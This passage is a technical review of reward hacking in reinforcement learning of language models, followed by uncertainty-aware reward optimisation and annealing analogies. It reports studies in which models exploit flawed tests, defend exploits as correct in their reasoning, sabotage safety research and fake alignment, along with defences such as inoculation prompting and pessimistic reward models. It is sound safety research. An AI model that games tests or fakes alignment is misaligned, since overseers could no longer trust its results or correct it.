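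The updates end once every rollout in a group succeeds through the exploit and gets the same reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, the exploit rate reached nearly 100%, after which updates almost stopped. Finding the exploit early therefore didn't lead to much more training on exploits than finding it late.

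### Exploit rates in finished models

Other researchers have looked for traces of this process in models that companies have already trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching server logs or making a program faster. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, as public tests of AI agents often do. The study then used fixed rules to flag exploits in the records of the models' attempts. A manual check of 50 flagged attempts found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged ones found no missed exploits.

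DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, whereas V3's later training relied mostly on imitating example responses. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, do not overlap. The design implies about 275 scored results per model, or one or two exploits by V3 and about 38 by R1-Zero. The breakdown by type of task deserves less weight because it gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8%, while a single exploit among the roughly 60 steps of each type would already be 1.7%.

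The gap is real, but it could have causes other than reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. R1-Zero also skipped the supervised stage, which might have taught it to respect the intent of an instruction, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. Within the other companies' ranges, too, models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3 at OpenAI, but differences in capability or training data could contribute. Two Claude models scored 0%, although they were also trained with reinforcement learning. None of these figures measure what a model tried during training, so they can't be used to separate discovery from reinforcement.

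In a second comparison, which is more relevant to the table above, Thaman made the tasks harder but left the same shortcuts open. The median honest solution rose from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, though that increase is too small to be significant on its own. If models also turn to exploits more often on hard problems during training, they are most likely to discover them on the problems where one success gets the largest update.

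Closing the shortcuts with stricter checks and tighter file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). If the same measures made a one-in-100,000 exploit rarer by the same proportion during training, the chance of finding it within 100 steps would fall from 64% to 12%, but the chance within 1,000 steps would still be 72%. Thaman expects diminishing returns from such measures as models get better at finding subtle flaws.

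### Between the first exploit and frequent exploitation

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model through training on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete test suite with three known flaws, while a complete suite served as the gold standard, and the model saw neither suite. The share of solutions passing the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share passing the flawed suite rose to 86%.

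At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what gap in the tests might explain that. Two other language models graded the replies. The model's ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests' results at step 47, and its ability to identify a gap at step 103. Exploits came to make up a steady quarter of its attempts only at step 164.

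The combined score also helped predict later exploit rates. Among checkpoints where under 5% of attempts were exploits, those with a high score reached 37% twenty steps later, while those with a low score reached only 5%. A developer who watched only the exploit rate would have treated the two groups alike. When the researchers removed the internal activation patterns associated with these abilities, exploits fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding accuracy barely changed, though ordinary failures on the flawed tests increased.

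The model may not have understood the tests before it first exploited them. In one example that Beigi and colleagues trace, it was already submitting an exploit at step 40, and its reasoning described the answer as correct. By step 140 it acknowledged that the answer did not solve the problem but submitted it anyway. Across fixed examples of exploits, the share of its reasoning that defended them as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. The first exploits may thus have been mistakes that happened to pass, and the model may have learned why they worked only afterwards, through the reward. On that reading, the score gives early warning of the reinforcement stage but little information about discovery.

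The researchers then copied the model at step 180, when 40% of its attempts were exploits, and trained the copies with different rewards. When they closed two of the flaws, the model exploited the third. Under the complete test suite, the exploit rate dropped to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to recognise the flaws hardly declined. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, frequent exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Correcting the reward had suppressed the exploits, but the model did not need to discover them again once the flaws returned. These results come from coding tasks with three planted flaws, and other domains may differ.

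### How prior knowledge changes what a model tries

The most discussed experiment on this subject, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), trained models in coding environments that the company uses for its own products. The models learned about the exploits beforehand, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents such as invented articles and blog posts, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) says that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without such help. In the terms used above, the documents and prompts raised p, and ordinary reinforcement then made the models use the exploits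 more often.

The experiment became famous because models that had learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with their training aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow fault leads to misconduct in unrelated situations.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the design with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Documents alone made exploits possible but extremely rare before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned them despite an instruction not to use them. To get any exploitation from documents alone, the researchers had to encourage exploration by sampling larger groups and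 raising the limit on how much a token's probability can increase. This is a practical observation, since they did not run a controlled comparison of the two settings, but it fits the discovery arithmetic.

Most models learned exploits despite a KL penalty, at most penalty strengths, though in one series of runs a weaker penalty made them learn exploits faster. In two pairs of runs, the stronger penalty led the model to more often describe an honest attempt in its written reasoning while using an exploit in its final answer. Golechha and colleagues regard this finding as preliminary. The policy may have stayed close to the reference in the reasoning, which makes up most of the text, while changing the part that earned the reward.

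Models do not always need prior knowledge of an exploit to find it. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and a second open model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of flawed coding environments without telling them about any exploit. Both found their first exploits fairly easily. In the British experiment, GPT-OSS-120b failed to do so despite having read about the exploits, so the environments seem to matter at least as much as the model. Yudelson and Ivanov also arranged the tasks in an order that encouraged discovery. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* likewise reports exploits that models found by chance and then amplified, as well as others that were rewarded from the start.

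The wider harm appears less consistently than the exploits. Jose and Stastny reproduced it in their Llama model, and Golechha and colleagues found it in some tests and some models. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost none, even though their models exploited new coding environments too. One of their explanations is that a model that reads about exploits beforehand comes to treat them all as a single trait and associates that trait with malice. A model that discovers many unrelated exploits on its own may learn only those exploits.

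### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

If a model's existing associations with an exploit affect what it learns from using it, developers could try to change those associations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives the general argument for this. Training explores motivations as well as actions, and the essay defines motivations as internal features that influence behaviour across many situations. Two rollouts with the same action get the same reward, even if the model treats the exploit as a permitted exercise in one and as a way to cheat in the other. Developers can therefore favour the first motivation without giving up any reward, so the reward should create less pressure to work around their intervention.

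The main technique of this kind is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and developers remove that instruction before the model goes into use. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training does less to change how the model acts when the instruction is absent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings where models learned by imitating examples. It reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the skills they wanted to teach. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training also worked better during it, although Anthropic notes that some prompts worked on a model without instruction training even though they hadn't drawn out the behaviour beforehand.

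Jose and Stastny tested the method with reinforcement learning, in five runs per condition. Models that trained under a prompt permitting the exploit learned it as thoroughly as the others, but scored about as low on evaluations of broader misalignment as models that had never learned it. The researchers also tried to instil the same attitude before this training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse that view, even when challenged, and was then quicker to learn to exploit the tests. It also ended up more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure across four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models with neither the documents nor the permission. A model's stated view of exploits therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what it will learn from using them.

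### Objections to inoculation

Inoculation prompting makes the model discover exploits faster. Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, which learned the exploits first when asked to use them and last when forbidden to. If permission raises an exploit's chance from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, one training step gives the same 64% chance of finding it that previously took 100 steps. In the same experiment, misalignment rates on two tests were highest under inoculation prompts, contrary to the findings of Anthropic and of Jose and Stastny. The experiment covered only one small model with one KL penalty.

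Removing the permission may not remove the behaviour either. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a number puzzle almost every time during training and almost never once the permission was removed. But Kohonen, writing on the forum LessWrong, reports that inoculated models in the Anthropic experiment still used exploits almost half the time, even when the new prompt told them not to. A puzzle has one easily recognised setting, whereas ordinary programming tasks share many features with the training tasks, any of which could trigger the learned behaviour. Kohonen concludes that inoculation helps against bad generalisation but does little to stop the exploits themselves.

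Even the reduction in broader misalignment could be partly an artefact of testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model may tie what it learns to the training prompt, so that any change of prompt makes the behaviour seem to fade. They examined seven set-ups and warn that researchers can misread the results unless they control for this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example. After GPT-4.1 learned to imitate insecure code under an inoculation prompt, it looked well behaved in the standard test but misaligned under several other prompts, including harmless ones. This training used fixed examples, so the result may not fully apply to reinforcement learning.

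The essay on motivations acknowledges that training might change only how a model describes its aims, not what drives its behaviour. No experiment has yet separated the effect of exploring motivations from that of exploring actions. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a related fallback. In case developers cannot prevent exploits, they prepare a harmless form of reward-seeking for the exploits to reinforce.

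### Discouraging exploits while sampling

Inoculation uses the same prompt to sample responses and to train on them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses two different prompts. The policy samples responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, which makes exploits rarer. It is then trained on those responses as if they answered a more permissive prompt, so it learns to behave well even when the instructions would allow misbehaviour. If the sampling prompt lowers an exploit's chance from one in a million to one in ten million, the probability of finding it in 100 steps falls from 10% to 1%.

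In the paper's experiments, the method kept models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery and interference with the code that evaluates them. Kohonen prefers this approach for the same reason, and interprets the results as showing that steering sampling away from exploits often eliminated them, though the samples were small.

A strict prompt probably helps most before the model first discovers an exploit. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a stern prohibition to the training of a model that already relied on exploits, its exploit rate dipped but soon recovered. They kept the prohibition in place during the update, so this did not test recontextualization, but the result is consistent with the quick relapse that Beigi and colleagues observed. A strict prompt also doesn't repair the reward, so an exploit that still turns up as the only success in a group of 16 has the same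 advantage of 3.9.

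## Uncertain rewards: when to seek them and when to avoid them

Training usually treats a score on strange text as if it were as reliable as a score on text that resembles the labelled examples. It could tell the two apart if the reward model also gave a margin of error. Suppose the model scores response A at 1.0 ± 0.1 and response B at 1.2 ± 0.5, where the second number is one standard deviation. Optimism ranks responses by their score plus a multiple of the uncertainty, and pessimism ranks them by their score minus that multiple. With a multiple of 1, they disagree:

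| Ranking | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 1.1 | 1.7 | B |
| Score alone | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Pessimism | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |

Pessimism picks A whenever the multiple is above 0.5. Optimism picks B, as the score alone does, but it would still pick B if B scored only 0.8, because B's total would be 1.3 and A's would be 1.1.

### Whether a label will come

In the bandit setting, the optimistic score is called an upper confidence bound. After n pulls of a machine that pays one coin or nothing, the standard error of its average is at most 0.5/√n. Suppose one machine has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and another 0.5 over 4. Adding twice this maximum to each average gives upper bounds of 0.7 and 1.0, so the player pulls the second machine. If that machine really is worse, further pulls lower its bound, and the player goes back to the first.

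This works because every pull gives the player new information. In the version of the example where B scores 0.8, suppose B's true reward is equally likely to be 1.3 or 0.3, while A's is exactly 1.0. Trying B once loses 0.2 on average compared with using A. If the trial produces a reliable label, the policy can then use B if its reward is 1.3 and A if it is not, for an average of 1.15. That is 0.15 better than always using A, so after two more uses the average gain exceeds the initial loss. If no label comes, a policy that prefers B loses 0.2 on average every time.

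Optimism is therefore useful when a label will correct a mistake before people rely on the policy. Even without a label, B in the original example is the better choice on average as long as its score of 1.2 is right on average, so the lack of a label is not by itself a reason for pessimism. Pessimism makes sense if a bad response does more harm than a good one does good, or if the policy has searched through many responses and picked B because of its high score.

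Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar responses all have a true reward of zero, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of their scores averages about 1.6, which beats a familiar response that has a true reward of 1.0 and scores 1.0 ± 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score still leaves the unfamiliar response ahead, at 1.1 to 0.9. The familiar response ranks first only if more than about 1.6 standard deviations are subtracted. A procedure that optimises harder needs to subtract more, and the threshold rises to about 2.8 if the search covers 60,000 unfamiliar responses.

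### Measuring uncertainty in order to seek it

Preference learning is online when the policy keeps generating new pairs of responses for labellers to compare, and offline when training uses a fixed set of comparisons. Many online methods explore passively, relying on the randomness of the policy's sampling. An optimistic method instead favours responses with uncertain rewards.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, measure this uncertainty by comparing candidate reward functions. Two functions may agree on every pair that labellers have compared so far and still disagree about a new pair. The uncertainty of the new pair is the largest value that any two candidates give to

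disagreement on the new pair / √(ξ + sum of squared disagreements on earlier pairs)

where ξ is a small constant. If ξ = 0.01 and two functions disagree by 0.5 on the new pair but not at all on earlier ones, the ratio is 5. If they also disagreed by 0.5 on 24 earlier pairs, it is only 0.2, because the labels on those pairs already help to show which function is right. The bonus is a multiple of this uncertainty, capped at 1.

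With this bonus, regret over T rounds grows only as the logarithm of T, compared with the square root of T for the best methods in the ordinary bandit problem. The improvement comes from including the penalty for leaving the reference policy in the objective. Near the optimum of that penalised objective, an error in the estimated reward adds regret proportional to the square of the error. If the error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the added regret is about 1/t, which sums to about 14 over a million rounds, while the errors themselves would sum to about 2,000.

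The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates. In every round, the method also has to find the two candidates that disagree most, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can take a lot of computation.

### VPO: optimism without a margin of error

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid calculating uncertainty. Their method, VPO, picks the reward function r that minimises

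prediction loss on the labels − α × V(r)

V(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The second term favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well. Where there are many labels, an inflated reward would predict them badly, so the second term raises rewards most where the labels leave them uncertain.

In the example, suppose the labels constrain B's reward b like a Gaussian with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The prediction loss is (b − 1.2)²/(2 × 0.25). Without the KL penalty, VPO minimizes this loss minus αb, which gives b = 1.2 + 0.25α. VPO therefore adds a bonus of α times the variance without computing the variance.

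Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so VPO could also inflate V(r) by adding the same number to every reward. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require the rewards to average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy. This condition also simplifies the method. By the formula behind DPO, r(y) = β ln [p(y)/q(y)] + β ln Z, and the last term equals V(r). Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's responses gives

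V(r) = −β × average of ln [p(y)/q(y)]

VPO can therefore train the policy directly, using the DPO loss plus a term that makes the calibration policy's responses less likely. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, exploration means moving away from the reference, which is the opposite of what a KL penalty does.

Cen and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T if the reward is a linear function of known features of the response. But the bound contains the factor e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward function's parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000, so the bound shows how regret grows but is little help in estimating its size in practice.

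In a simulated bandit with ten arms, VPO had slightly more regret than a method without the bonus for the first 100 rounds and less later. When Cen and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise posts, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than that of online DPO but ended higher. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the two methods had nearly equal win rates after three rounds, 22.15% for VPO and 22.19% for DPO.

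### Why the opponent matters

Xie and colleagues introduced a similar method, XPO, in 2024. Its bonus also favours reward functions with a high attainable value, and its analysis treats each token as a separate decision. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the guarantees for both XPO and VPO require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

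This follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If two good responses score 5 and 6 points above a weak one, they beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so comparisons with the weak response hardly show which of the two is better. Labellers would need about 4,000 of these comparisons to separate the win rates by two standard errors. If they compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

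Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the opponent. The bonus depends on the probability of beating an opponent policy, which cannot exceed 1, instead of on the reward. The opponent stays fixed for a while, and then the newly trained policy replaces it. Even a weak opponent is useful at first, because a policy that beats it most of the time must be better by at least a fixed amount. Replacing the opponent about as many times as there are points in the reward range produces one good enough for informative comparisons.

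The number of comparisons that SE-POPO needs grows at most with the seventh power of the reward range, R. Doubling the range from 10 to 20 points multiplies this bound by 128, but would multiply a bound proportional to e^R by about 22,000. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features and that the true reward is among the candidates, and it requires a very weak KL penalty.

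Chen and colleagues tested the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows win rates after three rounds. The preference model that labelled the training data also judged the results in the first two columns. The last column uses AlpacaEval 2.0, which has its own judge.

| Method | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
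| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

The researchers argue that testing a method with a separate judge reveals little about it, since in real use the same people would label the training data and judge the results. That is reasonable if people supply the labels. Here a reward model supplied them, so if it overrated a response, each new label would confirm the mistake. The first two columns can't show this, so the last one is more informative about overoptimisation. The optimistic methods also did best in that column, and its benchmark adjusts for length, though their answers were about 4% longer than DPO's, which the researchers attribute to the exploration term.

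### Pessimism through disagreement

When developers will get no more labels, they need to know which scores to distrust. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. They compared combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance.

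Suppose four models score a suspicious response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3, while all five score an ordinary response at 0.8. The suspicious response has an average of 1.0, so averaging ranks it higher. Its lowest score is −3, and its variance is 4, which gives it −1.0 under the third rule if λ = 0.5, so both pessimistic rules rank the ordinary response higher.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human labellers often disagree about that much. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than a single proxy's by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

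Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score.

The researchers also measured how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the average score, but only by about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. This suggests that ordinary optimisation pushes the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagree.

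Developers can make VPO pessimistic by reversing the sign of its bonus, so that it favours reward functions under which even the best policy would score lower. The extra term becomes a forward KL penalty when the reference policy is used as the calibration policy. On a test of science questions, DPO became less accurate after about 1,000 training steps, while pessimistic VPO held its accuracy.

### Errors that every model shares

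An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. The five reward models in the experiments by Coste and colleagues started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. If longer answers always win in that data, all five models can learn to overrate length, and they will then give a very long answer similarly high scores.

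Adding more models doesn't solve this. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. Disagreement between the models reflects only the individual part, so the ensemble looks more reliable than it is.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this problem from *Helping or Herding?*, in which Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles help but that their members can fail in the same way. Taking the lowest score can even do worse than averaging if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

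One remedy is to train each member on different data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into parts and train one policy on each. The final policy gives every response a probability based on the lowest that any member gives it. Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. The minimums are 10%, 40% and 0%. Leaving out a correction that the method applies to each member, the final probabilities are these minimums scaled to sum to 100%, which gives 20%, 80% and 0%.

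Barla and colleagues report better results than DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Splitting the data makes the ensemble members' errors more independent when those errors come from random sampling, but it cannot remove a bias shared by all the labels. It also gives each member less data to learn from, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full dataset.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

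Another approach is to find the responses that the reward model is most likely to overrate and lower their scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses and picks the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

(score of the picked response − score of a reference response) + w × prediction loss on the labels

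The first part lowers the highest scores. The second part, weighted by w, counteracts this where the labels support a high score. If a response scores well only because no labels contradict it, the second part does little to keep its score from falling.

Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, using PPO with and without a KL penalty. They used a larger language model to judge how often the smaller model's summaries beat human ones.

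| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, optimising the ordinary reward model ruined the policy. Optimising the pessimistic model produced a policy that moved 114 nats from the reference and still did about as well as the best policy that stayed close. So a large KL divergence is dangerous when the reward model is wrong about the responses the policy moves towards, but it is not harmful in itself.

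The table also shows that too much pessimism can hurt performance. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. Xu and colleagues argue that the penalty ruled out good policies for being far from the reference, even though the reward model had already accounted for the risk. This result comes from one small model on one task.

PET has a related limit. Its guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that the labelled data covers well. If an excellent response is unlike anything in the data, a pessimistic reward model may rank it below a mediocre one.

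A penalty that depends on uncertainty could avoid some of this loss. GARDO, a training method for image models from December 2025, applies the KL penalty only to samples with uncertain rewards. The usual penalty discourages any response that the reference model rarely produces, even if its high score is well established. A selective penalty can leave such responses alone and still restrain the policy where scores are uncertain. But if the uncertainty estimate wrongly treats an exploit's reward as certain, the exploit will avoid the penalty too.

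### How pessimistic to be

Hahami and colleagues propose a way to choose the amount of pessimism. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over the reward a response might deserve. An imaginary adversary may then shift this distribution towards lower rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

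pessimistic reward = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the original distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). The optimistic version, β ln E[e^(r/β)], gives μ + σ²/(2β).

For the two responses at the start of this section, the pessimistic rewards are 1.0 − 0.005/β for A and 1.2 − 0.125/β for B, so A scores higher whenever β is below 0.6. At DeepSeek's KL penalty of 0.04, B's reward drops from 1.2 to −1.9. Using the same β for the penalty and the adversary would therefore rule out many uncertain but good responses. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for simplicity and note that the two can differ.

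The formula contains the three ensemble rules as special cases. It approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. For a Gaussian distribution, it matches the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The Gaussian formula can be too pessimistic when the scores aren't Gaussian. For the suspicious response, with four scores of 2 and one of −3, the exact formula gives −2.2 at β = 0.5. The Gaussian formula, using the usual sample variance of 5, gives −4, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the distribution's finer shape. Even the variance has a typical error of about 71% when estimated from five models.

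The account is purely theoretical, and it helps only if the distribution reflects the reward model's actual errors. This is hard to ensure with standard training, which records only which response the labeller preferred. A comparison that would split people 51% to 49% can look the same in the data as one on which 99% would agree. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident the labeller was.

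### Retraining between rounds

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels could reduce the need for pessimism, since each round removes some uncertainty, though DeepSeek's second round helped less than its first. Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would still help when the reward model is retrained, but did not test this.

Cen and colleagues' AlpacaEval results also level off. Over successive rounds, their DPO baseline had win rates of 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2%, while VPO had 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2%. A language model supplied the labels, so the plateau could mean that the policies had little left to learn, or that they had begun to learn the labelling model's errors.

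The choice of responses to label matters as well. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of collecting pairs for DPO. When both responses came from the latest policy, the win rate rose from 87.0% after the second round to 91.2% after the third. When one response came from the original model, the win rate rose only from 86.8% to 89.4%. The latest policy nearly always beat the original model, so the labels on those pairs provided little information about how to improve further.

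But if both responses come from the latest policy, the labels cover only what that policy still produces. If it gives response B 1% of the time and response A otherwise, about 200 of 10,000 pairs will contain both. If B's probability has fallen to one in 100,000, the expected number is 0.2, so more rounds of labelling will do little to correct B's score. Even with fresh labels, reinforcement learning can concentrate on the more common of two equally good responses, so a policy can lose variety while its reward model improves.

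Pessimism during data collection makes this worse. With B at 1.2 ± 0.5, a pessimistic policy keeps choosing A and never gets the label that would show B's true value. Developers could avoid this by collecting labels with an optimistic policy and releasing a pessimistic one. If the new labels move B to 1.6 ± 0.1, its pessimistic score rises to 1.5, above A's 0.9, and the released policy will choose B too.

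## What annealing, restarts and surrogate-based search teach

Classical search heuristics need only a score, whereas optimism and pessimism also need an estimate of how wrong that score might be. Researchers designed these heuristics for problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where a program can measure any solution exactly but can't try them all. They usually explore widely at first, accept some worse solutions along the way, and start again from somewhere else if the search gets stuck. Some of these practices also help with proxy rewards, but others do harm.

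### Simulated annealing

The simplest search is hill climbing, which makes a small change to the current solution and keeps the change if the score rises. It stops at the first local optimum, a solution that scores higher than all its neighbours but not necessarily higher than everything else. Simulated annealing, which dates from the early 1980s and imitates the slow cooling of a solid, gets past such points by sometimes accepting a worse solution. If a change alters the score by Δ, the algorithm always accepts it when Δ is zero or positive, and otherwise accepts it with probability

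exp(Δ/T)

where T is the temperature. A loss of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1. The search starts hot and cools down, so it wanders at first and ends up climbing.

If the temperature T stays fixed for long enough, the share of time that the search spends at a solution x becomes proportional to e^(f(x)/T), where f is the score. Suppose two neighbouring solutions have scores that differ by δ, and the search proposes moves between them equally often in each direction. It accepts every move to the better solution but only a fraction e^(−δ/T) of the moves to the worse one. Moves in the two directions therefore balance when the search spends e^(δ/T) times as long at the better solution, which is the ratio the formula gives. As T approaches zero, the share of time spent at the highest-scoring solution approaches one. Running the search at a very low temperature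 from the start is impractical because, as Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) explain in *Simulated Annealing*, it can take far too long to settle into this distribution.

The best-known theorem on the method concerns how slowly to cool. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, considered temperatures of the form

T(t) = c / log(1 + t)

after t steps, and proved that the search converges to the best solutions exactly when c is at least as large as a certain depth d. Robini and Reissman (2011) define this depth as the largest barrier between a non-optimal solution and an optimal one. In terms of a score, it is how far the search has to descend from the worst trap, on the easiest route out, before it can reach the top.

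A rough argument explains the condition. The chance of escaping a trap of depth d in one attempt is about e^(−d/T), which equals (1 + t)^(−d/c) under this schedule. If c is at least d, the sum of these chances over all future steps is infinite, so the search always escapes eventually. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the search can stay trapped forever.

The schedule is too slow to use. With c = 1, the temperature falls to 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and to 0.05 only after 485 million. In practice, people multiply the temperature by a constant slightly below one at each step, which the theorem doesn't cover. According to Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, the constants in the known bounds on convergence speed are too large to prove that annealing is faster than trying every solution. Annealing had mixed results in the applications they review. It found shorter routes than repeated hill climbing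 but consistently lost to a specialised algorithm.

### How far the likeness to a KL penalty goes

The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to q(y)e^(r(y)/β), where q is the reference policy and r is the reward. This is the same as annealing's distribution, with β as the temperature, only if q gives every response the same probability and so cancels.

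A uniform reference over texts would be useless, though. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them made sense, their reward would have to be 921β higher than that of the others for them to receive half of the total probability. A real reference policy already puts most of its probability on sensible responses before training on the reward begins.

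Annealing lowers its temperature, T, towards zero to finish at the single highest score, whereas developers normally keep the corresponding temperature, β, above zero to prevent that outcome. Hajek's depth also has no obvious counterpart in language model training. Annealing moves between neighbours and has to cross every valley in its path, but a language model can sample any response it gives enough probability, and each update changes the probabilities of many responses at once. A language model's sampling temperature is different from both T and β because it adjusts probabilities without regard to reward.

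### Three peaks

The case for using these heuristics in training assumes that the score is the goal, that a search succeeds if it reaches the global optimum and fails if it stops at a local one, and that extra evaluations never hurt because the search can always keep the best solution it has seen. All three assumptions hold for the shortest-route problem.

Now suppose that a landscape has three peaks, in this order from left to right:

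| Peak | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 2 | 1.8 |
| False | −1 | 3 |

The proxy reward drops to 0.5 in the valley between the modest and good peaks, and to 0.3 between the good and false ones. A search that starts on the left and only climbs will stop at the modest peak, where the true reward is 1. At a temperature of 0.15, annealing needs about 28 attempts to cross the first valley (e^(0.5/0.15)) but about 22,000 to cross the second (e^(1.5/0.15)). After 1,000 steps, it will probably be at the good peak. If it cools as slowly as Hajek's theorem requires, with c at least 1.5, it ends at the false peak, where the true reward is −1.

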